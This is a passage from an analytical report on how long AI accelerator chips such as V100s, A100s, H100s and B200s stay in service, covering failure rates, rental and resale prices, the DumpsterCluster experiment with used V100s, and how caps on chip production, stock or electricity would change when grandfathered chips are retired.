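An incumbent with a million chips would still have about 904,000 after ten years if 1 per cent failed each year, and about 389,000 if 9 per cent did. Even the highest rate in the table, which is almost certainly too high for H100s of the age Meta was using, would take more than seven years to halve the stock. Wear could therefore end the exemption within a few years only if chips failed far more often than in any of these fleets.

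### What a constant rate leaves out

The table's figures become less believable towards the right. At a constant 1 per cent a year, half the chips would still be working after 69 years, which nobody expects. Engineers usually describe failure rates with a "bathtub curve": failures are common at first, rare for some years and then common again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the first two stages on Delta, where serious errors came every nine minutes during testing and every 1.4 hours afterwards. They found no clear trend after that.

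In a hypothetical fleet, 1 per cent of the chips fail each year for eight years, and then the rate doubles every year. After ten years 87 per cent are still working, not far below the 90 per cent in the table, but after fourteen years only 16 per cent are left. For the first eight years, this fleet's failure records would look the same as those of a fleet that would last for decades.

Wear may also cause faults that a count of dead chips would miss. Jouppi and colleagues note that ageing silicon can develop marginal defects that corrupt a calculation without causing a visible error. Google built self-testing circuits into Ironwood, the TPU it introduced in 2025, partly to find chips that become faulty in service. Google takes the defective units out of use immediately and repairs them later. Owners of older chips without such circuits have to rely more on software checks.

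The chips that matter most to a treaty are too new for anyone to know how long they last. H100s first reached customers in late 2022 and Blackwell chips, the next generation, in late 2024, so the oldest are about four and two years old. Recent shipments make up most of the world's computing power, so most of a stock grandfathered today would be about this age or younger. Older models may be a poor guide to how reliable these chips are. According to Network World, a Blackwell chip can draw up to 1,000 watts, compared with just over 700 for the H100's generation. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error 3.2 times as often as an A100. Cui and colleagues think this is mainly because the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory, yet it has no more spare rows. Remapping failed eight times on the H100s in 146 days and never on the A100s in 895. However, the H100s had far fewer faults outside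 the memory.

A shared defect can make thousands of chips fail at about the same time. If 10,000 chips each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the owner can expect to lose about 100, and very rarely more than 130. Titan's resistor was in every GPU of the old batch, so their failures were not independent. A few chip models account for much of the world's AI computing power, so a similar flaw in one of them could shrink several countries' grandfathered stocks at once.

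Heat probably makes chips fail more often, but studies differ on how much. Failures on Titan were strongly related to heat and use. Oles and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on Summit's memory errors, although chips used more heavily over their lives were more prone to them. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link with temperature, power or utilisation. One likely reason for the difference is that Titan was air-cooled and the part that failed was a resistor, whereas the later studies looked at memory errors, and Summit was water-cooled.

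Owners can also choose how hard to run their chips. Shilov reports that, according to the architect, lighter use would make GPUs last longer. Cloud companies have little reason to run chips lightly while the chips lose value quickly, but under a tight cap, an owner might accept less computing power now to have more later. But switching chips off to preserve them could be a mistake. Jon Peddie, a graphics-hardware analyst quoted by Network World, says that turning a chip on and off does more damage than running it steadily, because repeated heating and cooling strains its connections.

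A shortage of spare parts could take machines out of service before their chips wear out. Technicians can replace fans, power supplies and network cards as long as someone still makes them. An H100's memory is much harder to replace because it shares a package with the processor. If production stopped, owners would have to take parts from failed machines or rely on specialist repairs, as some owners of restricted chips in China already do.

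Large installations already contain spare chips. Ironwood chips come in groups of 9,216, and according to Jouppi and colleagues, each group can run four jobs of 2,048 chips with 1,024 left as substitutes. If technicians could move working chips freely to fill the gaps, those spares would last about twelve years at an annual replacement rate of 1 per cent, but little more than two years at 5 per cent. After that, the group could no longer run all four jobs at once.

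Old chips can also lose software support. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13 of CUDA, the software on which most AI programs for its chips depend, without support for the V100, about eight years after announcing the chip. A V100 still works with older versions, but its owner gradually loses access to new features and, eventually, security fixes. Updates can also affect how reliable a chip appears. Summit's logs show a large increase in failed attempts to retire bad memory soon after a new operating system was installed in August 2021. Oles and colleagues traced the increase mostly to a few users' programs, not to ageing hardware. On Delta, better Nvidia drivers seem to have reduced some kinds of fault.

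Under a cap, Nvidia would have good reason to support old chips for longer, because its customers could not simply buy new ones. But owners in other countries would depend on an American company, and therefore on what the American government allowed it to supply. Google writes the software for its own TPUs, and has kept the same basic software framework since the 2017 model, so it could support its grandfathered chips for as long as it liked.

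## How fast do newer chips make older ones uncompetitive?

Between early 2023 and late 2025, the H100 lost about a third of its rental value each year. Meanwhile, new chips' performance per dollar rose by about 50 per cent a year, and their performance per watt by about 40 per cent. Developers usually stop using old chips in the largest training runs within a few years, but old chips can run finished models for much longer. One team ran finished models for a year on used V100s, which now cost about $60 each. With a large model, though, those chips needed about 40 times as much electricity as new ones to process the same amount of text.

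### Four generations of Nvidia chips

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared four successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The table combines their figures with Nvidia's power ratings. The B200 price includes a share of the cost of the server that houses the chip.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
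| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 or 80 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | 900 | 1,555 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Links to other chips (GB a second) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Rated power (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Energy at full speed (joules per trillion operations) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Price in March 2026 | $60 used | $1,900 or $5,800 used | $18,500 used | $75,000 new |

The B200 has 18 times the computing speed of the V100, 12 times the memory, nine times the memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory) and six times the link speed between chips. How far a V100 lags behind a B200 therefore depends on what the job needs most.

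Newer chips can also work with shorter numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for AI. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the B200 does 9,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, four times its 16-bit speed. Nvidia's 2026 successor to the B200's generation, Rubin, is at least 56 times as fast as the A100 at low precision but has only 11 times its memory bandwidth, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* by the investment firm Wing VC.

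Google's chips are improving quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, to two million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU shipped was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

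Epoch AI measures progress across the whole market by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave this figure in November 2026.

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, both from the same generation as the B200, offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought in 2025. Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. These last two figures overstate the chips' advantage, because Epoch AI uses what Amazon and Google pay to have them made, which leaves out a profit margin like Nvidia's.

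Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still buying H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to the next generation. Someone who bought H100s in early 2023 therefore faced little competition from better chips for more than a year, and then a sudden increase. Growth since Nvidia's P100 of 2016 has also averaged about 49 per cent a year, and the GB300 now offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as that chip.

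Improved performance per dollar explains less than half of the growth in the computing power sold. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year.

Energy efficiency has improved by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives that rate in 2026. At that pace, a new chip does 5.4 times as much work with the same amount of electricity as one five years older. The four Nvidia chips in the table improved more slowly, by a little under 30 per cent a year at 16-bit precision.

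All these trends rely on peak speeds from specification sheets, which can understate how far an old chip has fallen behind. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted H100-equivalents would not capture that difference.

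### How far rents fell

The H100 reached customers in quantity in early 2023 and at first rented for about $4.70 an hour, according to *$2 H100s*, a 2024 essay by Cheah, a co-founder of the AI hosting company Featherless.AI. Start-ups rushing to train their own models then pushed the price above $8. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) dates this peak to late 2024, which must be a mistake, because Cheah was already describing rents of about $2 that year.

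Crosley also quotes an index from the data company Silicon Data. The figure for October 2025 comes from *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that surveys more than 100 providers and renters each month and checks their answers against actual transactions.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70, rising above $8 | Market rate in a shortage | Cheah |
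| Early 2024 | About $2.85 | Several providers' rates | Cheah |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Auctions of small, short rentals | Cheah |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |

The price fell 79 per cent from $8 to $1.70, but $8 was the peak of a shortage and $1.70 was the price of an ordinary one-year contract. Measured from $4.70, the fall is 64 per cent, or about a third a year. Better hardware alone would lower prices at almost exactly that rate. If a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance a year later, competition should cut the price of a given amount of computing by about 33 per cent.

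However, the timing does not fit that explanation, because rents fell fastest in 2023 and 2024, when performance per dollar was hardly improving. Cheah gives other causes: delayed shipments of H100s were arriving, the largest AI developers were moving to their own data centres, and smaller companies had given up training models from scratch and were reselling time they had reserved. Much of the early fall was therefore due to the end of a shortage. Obsolescence probably explains more of the later fall. Once much better chips were on sale, Silicon Data's index fell by 23 per cent in nine months, equivalent to about 29 per cent a year. Rents rose again in 2026.

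The A100's list price changed much less. Amazon began renting A100s in late 2020 at $32.77 an hour for eight, or $4.10 each, according to Neowin's *Amazon unveils the next generation of EC2 instances*. It still charged that in May 2025. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* then announced cuts of 33 per cent for A100s and 44 per cent for H100s, which brought the A100 down to $2.74 an hour.

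List prices are a poor guide to what providers earn from old chips. According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually change a posted price only when they have too many or too few customers. Amazon also sells spare capacity that it can take back at short notice, for about $1.30 an hour per A100 according to Vantage's *p4d.24xlarge*, a page on a price-comparison site. Even at list prices, though, a new generation could undercut the old one immediately. Amazon had been charging $3.06 an hour for each V100, according to TOP500, so the faster A100 cut the price of a calculation by nearly half on the day it launched.

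### What used chips sell for

Resale prices have fallen further than rents. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and sold for $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4 per cent. The 40 GB A100 fell 84 per cent, from $12,000 to $1,900.

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to these prices, P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price and t is the chip's age. The constant τ, the age at which the price has fallen to 37 per cent of its launch level, is about four years for the V100 and five for the A100. The exponent β is 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, and any value above 1 means the percentage lost each year increases with age.

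The curve is not reliable enough for forecasting. It implies a price of about $715 for a V100 in May 2024, but the team paid $215 that month, possibly with a bulk discount. They also had no resale prices for the first three or four years after launch, so the early part of the curve is an extrapolation.

The study gives a second A100 price, $5,800, because its performance tests used the version with 80 GB of memory. That version sells for three times as much as the one with half the memory, although both calculate at the same speed. Some of the price difference may come from the sellers or the format of the card, but it suggests that buyers of old chips care at least as much about memory as about speed.

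### The DumpsterCluster

To test whether discarded chips could still run modern language models, Cao and colleagues bought 128 V100s in 2024 for about $200 each, along with used processors, motherboards and network cards. The whole machine, called the DumpsterCluster, cost about $32,000, and a copy would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. They stress-tested the V100s, rejected unsuitable ones and ran the cluster for a year.

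The hardest test used a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, these take up 140 GB, far more than one V100 can hold. The usual software splits each layer across several chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. The team wrote software that gives each chip whole layers instead. A chip finishes its layers, passes the result to the next chip and starts on another request. The servers' ordinary processors handle the transfers, so the V100s can keep calculating.

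The next table shows the results for long prompts with short answers. A token is a word or part of a word. The last two rows use an American electricity price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | 128 used V100s | 8 used A100s (80 GB) | 8 used H100s | 8 new B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| Purchase price | $7,680 | $46,400 | $148,000 | $600,000 |
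| Tokens per second per $1,000 | 197 | 186 | 134 | 62 |
| Electricity per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Hardware and electricity per million tokens, over three years | $0.26 | $0.07 | $0.09 | $0.18 |

The V100s' throughput, which Cao and colleagues call competitive, is competitive only relative to price. The 128 V100s produced 4 per cent as much as eight B200s. They produced 3.2 times as much per dollar, but that figure compares the price of bare V100 cards with that of a complete B200 system. At the complete V100 cluster's price of $22,000, the advantage shrinks to about 11 per cent.

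The V100s did better on easier work. With short prompts and long answers, they produced about a tenth as much as the B200s. On an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on four V100s, the whole cluster produced 3.6 times as much as a single B200.

Electricity was the bigger problem. On long prompts, the V100s used about 40 times as much electricity per token as the B200s with the large model, and about four times as much with the small one. The true gap may be wider, because the study's carbon figures imply that each V100 drew only about 60 watts, which seems low for a busy card rated at 300 watts.

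At American prices, the V100s' electricity alone cost more per million tokens than a B200's electricity and purchase price together, so a V100 would be uncompetitive for this job even if it were free. In China, at the study's industrial electricity price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the V100s were cheaper than the B200s, at 12 cents per million tokens compared with 17. Including the rest of the cluster's hardware raises the V100 figure to about 22 cents.

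An uncompetitive chip can still be profitable to run. Customers were paying 88 cents per million tokens for a hosted model of this size, more than four times the V100s' electricity cost in the United States. The cheapest hardware in the table was the A100, a 2020 design, so a chip two generations behind can still be the best buy on the used market.

The cluster also adds to the evidence that old chips seldom break. It had 58 incidents in the year, and resets fixed 50 of them. Only one V100 failed permanently (0.8 per cent of the cluster's V100s), as did five ordinary processors and two network cards.

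### Why old chips leave the largest training runs first

theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* describes a typical career for an AI chip. It trains advanced models for two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and then does work that can wait, such as analysing data in batches. This is a rule of thumb, but there are good technical reasons for it.

Older chips also have less memory, so training a large model takes more of them. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the model itself. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB, enough to fill 70 V100s, 14 H100s or six B200s. More chips also have to communicate more, because they must combine their corrections before starting the next step. The V100's links carry data at only a third of the H100's rate, so its processors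 would spend more time waiting. Each added chip is also one more that can fail, and one failure can stop the whole run and send it back to the last saved copy, as in Meta's Llama 3 training.

Running a model tolerates slow links and faulty chips better than training does. Users' requests are mostly independent, so an owner can divide them among many small groups of chips, and a fault in one group leaves the others working. The DumpsterCluster's pipeline needed only about 3 GB a second between cards, around 1 per cent of what the V100's links can carry.

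A cluster can also become too small for frontier training while its chips are still current. Cheah reported in 2024 that clusters of about a thousand servers, which cost more than $50 million to build, were no longer big enough for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The energy efficiency of chips improves by only 40 per cent a year, so a site with a fixed electricity supply falls behind even if its owner replaces every chip.

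Old chips do not always move from training models to running them. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that H100s could still offer the best value for some training, while many large models ran best on GB300 systems, which closely link 72 chips. Old chips are better suited to smaller models. Wing VC notes that when a chip generates text for only a few users at a time, it does one or two operations for each byte it reads from memory, though it is designed for 200 to 300. Its speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where new chips have a smaller lead.

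In an open market, an incumbent's old chips would probably keep helping it serve the most users well after they stopped helping it train the best model.

### Scrapping a chip that still covers its costs

An owner short of electricity may remove a chip that is still profitable. In Kshirsagar's example, a site has 10 megawatts for its chips and cannot get more. It can run 25,000 A100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would do 2.9 times as much work.

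If each A100 rents for 60 cents an hour and uses 5 cents of electricity, the A100s bring in $15,000 an hour and easily cover their running costs. At the same price per calculation, the B200s would bring in about $43,300 an hour. Their purchase price, spread over five years, is about $17,100 an hour, leaving $26,200. The electricity bill is the same either way, so the owner gains about $11,000 an hour by replacing 25,000 working A100s with B200s. If the owner had electricity to spare, they would keep the A100s and install the B200s beside them.

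Higher rents make replacement more attractive in this example. If A100s rented for less than about 36 cents an hour, the B200s would not earn back their price quickly enough, and the A100s would stay in use.

The owner would probably sell the old chips rather than destroy them. Cao and colleagues think used chips suit places with cheap renewable electricity, and note that export controls on the newest technology affect used chips less. A latecomer with plenty of electricity could therefore buy an incumbent's old chips.

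### Better software for old chips

Better software can also make chips more productive after purchase. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) contrasts the yearly jumps in hardware with the daily improvements in software. The DumpsterCluster is an extreme case, since its V100s could run the large model only with software that divided the model among many cards.

Software also makes it harder to tell how obsolete a chip is. Cao and colleagues tested the B200s with a much newer version of the standard software than they used for the H100s and A100s. With the large model, on a sample of real conversations, eight B200s produced eight times as many tokens as eight H100s, although each B200 has only about 2.3 times the speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Some of that lead probably came from the newer software. SemiAnalysis reports that chips of the B200's generation now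 produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier work as chips of the H100's generation did a year earlier. That increase also includes a year of software improvements.

Better software raises an old chip's output, but the chip stays just as far behind if new chips gain as much. In an open market, programmers have good reason to focus on the newest chips, which supply most of the new computing power. If a cap made new chips scarce, improving software for old ones would be much more worthwhile.

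## When would an old chip be retired if new chips were capped?

If a treaty stopped the production of AI chips, owners would probably keep most old ones running until they broke or cost too much to repair. Owners now retire working chips mainly because better ones keep arriving, and a halt would remove that reason. Looser limits would have weaker effects, and a cap on data centres' electricity could even make owners replace their chips sooner than they do now.

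### What economists mean by depreciation

Economic depreciation is the value that a machine loses by getting older. Hulten and Wykoff (1980), in *Economic Depreciation and the Taxation of Structures in United States Manufacturing Industries*, define it by comparing the prices of a newer and an older machine on the same day. If q(s, t) is the price at date t of a machine that is s years old, its depreciation is

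D(s, t) = q(s, t) − q(s + 1, t).

Suppose two-year-old H100s sell for $20,000 today and three-year-old ones for $15,000. A two-year-old chip's economic depreciation over the next year is therefore $5,000. If a shortage adds $6,000 to the price of every used H100 during that year, the owner ends up with a three-year-old chip worth $21,000. Ageing still cost the owner $5,000, but the general rise in prices more than offset that.

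Hulten and Wykoff call depreciation "a price concept". A buyer pays for what a machine is expected to earn over the rest of its life, so a change in expected earnings changes its depreciation even if the machine stays the same. Hulten and Wykoff were studying buildings, where tax rules alone can have this effect. A treaty that made new chips scarce would probably have a much larger effect on the value of old ones.

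In 1963, the economist Zvi Griliches gave three reasons why a machine loses value with age (quoted in Diewert, 2008, *The Aggregation of Capital over Vintages*). The machine has fewer working years left, it works less well in those years, and its work is worth less because better machines exist. A halt to new chips would remove the loss caused by better machines but not the other two.

Better machines have sometimes caused nearly all of a computer's loss of value. Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002) fitted a model of retirement to estimates of depreciation from used-equipment prices. American official statistics assumed that mainframes lost about 30 per cent of their value a year, even after allowing for the better quality of new models. The model fitted mainframes best with no physical decay, which means that they lost value because their owners expected to retire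 them while they still worked. IBM repaired any wear under contracts sold with the machines. For storage devices, the best fit included physical decay of 6 per cent a year. Printers had improved much more slowly, and the model did not explain their prices.

### When it pays to switch a chip off

Economists call machines built in the same year a vintage. Diewert builds on a 1966 model of vintages by Solow, Tobin, von Weizsäcker and Yaari, in which better technology comes only in new machines. An old machine needs the same number of workers while wages rise. Eventually those wages exceed the value of the machine's output, and the owner retires it "permanently, unless the real wage should temporarily fall". How long the machine stays in use therefore depends on wages and prices as well as on how its maker built it.

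The same rule applies to AI chips, although their running costs are mostly electricity, cooling and upkeep, and falling rents matter more than rising costs. An owner should run a chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, counting the value of the slot it occupies as a cost.

The purchase price doesn't affect when a chip is retired, because it has already been spent. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) gives a simplified example in which an H100 server costs $7,025 a month in capital and $1,871 a month in hosting. With eight chips to a server, each H100 has to earn about $1.52 an hour to justify buying it, but only about $0.32 an hour to justify keeping it on. Even Research Affiliates, Brightman's firm, accepts that a chip stays in service while it covers its running costs.

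### A formula for economic life

Suppose that a chip first rents for R dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and that its rent falls at a continuous rate g. After t years the rent is R·e^(−gt). The owner switches the chip off at the age T when the rent has fallen to the running cost, R·e^(−gT) = c, which gives

T = ln(R/c) / g.

A fall in rent of 18 per cent a year corresponds to a g of 0.198, and one of 35 per cent to a g of 0.431. Amazon's A100s started at $4.10 an hour. If they cost 40 cents an hour to run and their rent falls by 18 per cent a year, their economic life is ln(10.25)/0.198, or about 12 years. If an H100 starts at $3 an hour, costs the same to run and its rent falls by 35 per cent a year, its economic life is ln(7.5)/0.431, or about 4.7 years.

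These inputs are realistic but uncertain. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI research assistant used in astronomy, found that specialist cloud companies charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100 in September 2026. An index quoted by Princeton CITP put the A100 at $1.35 an hour in December 2025, a fall of about 20 per cent a year from Amazon's launch price. That rate of decline would shorten its life to between ten and eleven years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of 16-bit computing speed falls by 30 per cent a year. If the H100's rent fell at that rate, its life would be 5.6 years.

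A chip's life depends most on g, the rate at which its rent falls. Halving g doubles the chip's life, while doubling the H100's starting rent adds only 1.6 years. Running costs also matter, though less. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, it costs 14 cents an hour to run and lasts 7.1 years.

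Competition links the starting rent to how fast it later falls, although the formula treats them as independent. If chips keep their value for longer, buyers can recover the purchase price over more years, so they can accept a lower rent at the start. Whelan's model includes this link. With a yearly running cost of 17 per cent of the purchase price, his estimate for mainframes, and interest of 6.75 per cent, a machine that does not decay is retired after about 6.4 years if g is 0.20 and 15.5 years if g is 0.05. Cutting g to a quarter keeps the machine in use 2.4 times as long, not four times. A tight production cap would weaken the link, because manufacturers could not respond to high rents by making more chips.

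### When electricity is scarce

Where electricity is scarce, an old chip's earnings must also cover the value of its slot, v. This is what the best available replacement would earn there after all its own costs, including its purchase price. Economic life becomes

T = ln(R/(c + v)) / g.

If v is 50 cents an hour, the A100's life falls from about 12 years to 7.6, and the H100's from 4.7 to 2.8.

Fifty cents an hour is a plausible value for a chip's slot. Patel, in the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, puts the yearly rent for a gigawatt of computing power at $10 billion to $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. If that cost is spread over five years without interest, the rent exceeds it and operating costs by $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year. The slot for an H100 using 1.4 kilowatts would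 then be worth 24 to 72 cents an hour. This estimate is rough, since interest would lower it and a longer life for the buildings would raise it.

Hardware can have a short economic life when efficiency improves quickly, as it did in Bitcoin mining. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, although miners depreciated them over five years. Their life was short because more efficient machines kept arriving and the old ones had little use besides mining.

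A slot has this extra value only if the owner can get a better chip for it. Kshirsagar expected H100s in power-limited data centres to become uneconomic once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were plentiful, but under a production cap, replacements might never become plentiful.

### What a halt to production would change

A complete halt would reduce v to whatever other users would pay for the slot. It would also change what determines the rent. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in the interview that with unlimited new chips, an H100 renting for $2 in 2024 would be worth $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. Customers would pay no more for old chips than the same work would cost on new ones. When new chips are scarce, the rent depends instead on how much customers can earn with an old chip.

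That amount can rise. Patel argued that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier, because it could run a much better model and produce more text with it. Better software can also increase a chip's output with the same model. SemiAnalysis found that three such improvements together raised a B300's output from about 1,000 tokens a second to 14,000.

By the time the H100 in the earlier example is two years old, its rent has fallen to $1.27 an hour. The next table shows how much longer it would be worth running, assuming it costs 40 cents an hour to run and its slot has no value.

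| Yearly fall in rent from then on | Remaining economic life |
|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 years |
| 18% | 5.8 years |
| 10% | 10.9 years |
| 5% | 22.5 years |
| None | No economic limit |

For the slower falls, the chip would probably break before it became unprofitable. At the low failure rates in the best records, most chips could last more than ten years.

The halt would also immediately make the chip much more valuable. If it were rented out every hour, it would earn about $8,300 after running costs before the 35 per cent fall in rent made it unprofitable. If rent stayed constant and the chip ran for eight more years, it would earn about $60,800, ignoring interest. Owners would have far more reason to repair chips and to resist any rule that made them give chips up.

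Owners might still retire a chip because of repair costs before it failed beyond repair. If running costs rise at a continuous rate h, economic life is ln(R/c)/(g + h). If the rent stayed at $1.27 and running costs rose by 15 per cent a year, the chip would be worth running for just over eight more years. Owners could delay retirement by using chips more gently or maintaining them better. Hulten and Wykoff recognised that owners can change how long their assets last in this way, but found the effect too difficult to include in their estimates.

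Some retired chips might also return to service, as the 1966 model allows when running costs fall. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao and colleagues' paper on their cluster of used V100s, predicts that millions of second-hand chips will reach the market with each replacement cycle. Owners or buyers could switch many of them back on if rents rose. A treaty that counted only chips in use when it began would miss chips that were sitting idle.

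### Why past lifespans are a poor guide

People who disagree about how long AI chips last often agree about why they lose value. Kshirsagar thinks accounting lives of five or six years are too long, while Ornn Compute argues in *On GPU Depreciation* that the fears about them are misplaced. Both attribute the loss of value more to new technology than to hardware failure. A lifespan observed in an open market therefore includes the effect of new chips, which a cap would change.

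Epoch AI's figures for training have the same limitation. They show when developers last used each chip design to train one of the ten largest models at the time. For the V100 and later designs that are no longer used this way, the median last use was 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. This measures how long a design stayed competitive with its successors. Without successors, developers would have to use the old design or train smaller models.

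AI models are a clearer example, because a finished model cannot wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Yet among leading models still on sale a year later, the median model's revenue had fallen by only about 8 per cent, because the market had grown so much. An old chip could likewise lose share in a growing market while still earning as much as before.

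The physical and competitive effects can go into one equation. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of data centres in space, adds a permanent failure rate λ to an obsolescence rate g. Over T years, a chip then delivers

(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) / (λ + g)

years' worth of work, measured against the newest chips throughout. If 1 per cent of chips fail each year and new ones become 40 per cent more efficient, ten years of service are worth 2.8 years of an up-to-date chip's work. If improvement stops, they are worth 9.5 years.

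### How the type of limit matters

| Limit | Effect on obsolescence | Most likely reason to retire an old chip |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to chip production | Stops, apart from software | Failure or repair costs |
| Production cap in H100-equivalents | Slows | Failure, or a shortage of electricity |
| Production cap in number of chips | Slows less | Failure, or a shortage of electricity |
| Stock cap in H100-equivalents | Slows | A new chip's lower running costs |
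| Stock cap in number of chips | Continues | A more powerful chip needs its place |
| Cap on electricity | Continues, possibly faster | A more efficient chip needs its electricity |
| Ban on large training runs only | Continues | Low rent |

A cap on the number of chips produced would still allow better designs. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which is growth of about 23 per cent a year, and that computing performance grew faster. Suppose the world has 10 million chips and the cap allows a million new ones a year, with each year's design 23 per cent more powerful than the last. After five years, total capacity would equal that of 19.7 million of the original chips, if none failed. If the cap instead limited new capacity to the equivalent of a million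 original chips a year, the total would be 15 million. Rents would fall only if capacity grew faster than demand.

Counting chips would also encourage buyers to choose the most powerful ones. Suppose a basic chip costs $20,000 and another does 2.5 times the work for $60,000. The basic chip is cheaper per unit of work. If each chip also needs a $50,000 permit, the totals are $70,000 and $110,000, and the powerful chip becomes cheaper per unit of work. Designers might therefore focus even more on making each chip powerful, although lower sales could leave them less money for research.

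Under a stock cap that counted chips, an owner at its limit could gain by replacing old chips with new ones. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a B200 with 2.3 times the speed might rent for $6.90. Ignoring the difference in running costs, each replacement would earn an extra $34,000 a year. That would repay the cost of the B200 in about 14 months at the $40,000 price in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, or in a little over two years at $75,000, which includes a share of the server. If the cap counted H100-equivalents, the B200 would use up 2.3 times as much of the allowance, so this gain would disappear. The owner would still save electricity, but those savings alone might take many years to repay the cost of a new chip.

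A cap on electricity gives owners a stronger reason to replace old chips, because each more efficient chip lets them do more work within the limit. SemiAnalysis reports that the best GB300 system produces about 17 times as much as the best H100 system at 8-bit precision. Even if each GB300 used twice as much electricity as an H100, replacing the old chips would increase a site's output more than eightfold. Such a cap would make grandfathered chips obsolete quickly but let total computing power keep growing.

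A ban on large training runs could make rents fall suddenly by removing an important source of demand. If the two-year-old H100's rent halved to 63 cents and then kept falling by 35 per cent a year, its remaining life would shrink from 2.7 years to 1.1. If chip production also stopped, the rent might stay at 63 cents, and the chip would still be worth running. Demand could also shift towards running existing models, which old chips do relatively well. If developers could no longer train stronger models, customers would probably use the existing ones for longer.

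None of these limits would guarantee software support. Whelan notes that old computers can cost more to support as they become less compatible with new software. For AI chips, this would raise c or reduce the work customers would pay for. Nvidia decided to stop supporting the V100. A similar decision under a halt could force owners to retire working chips, unless they could maintain the software themselves.

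## What happened to old AI chips when new ones were scarce?

When AI chips ran short in 2026, rental prices for H100s rose instead of falling, and CoreWeave rented out A100s, a 2020 design, on a contract that runs into 2029. V100s, which date from 2017, stayed almost worthless. In China, where American export controls have restricted Nvidia's best chips since 2022, repair firms keep old ones working. Scarcity seems to keep some old chips in use longer, as the theory of delayed retirement predicts. But new chips kept arriving in both cases, so neither was much like a cap on production.

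### The shortage of 2026

In the autumn of 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rents to go on falling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, SemiAnalysis found that the rent on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38 per cent. It tracks contracts because most rentals last six months or more, at prices that providers rarely post. By March, half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. (The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.)

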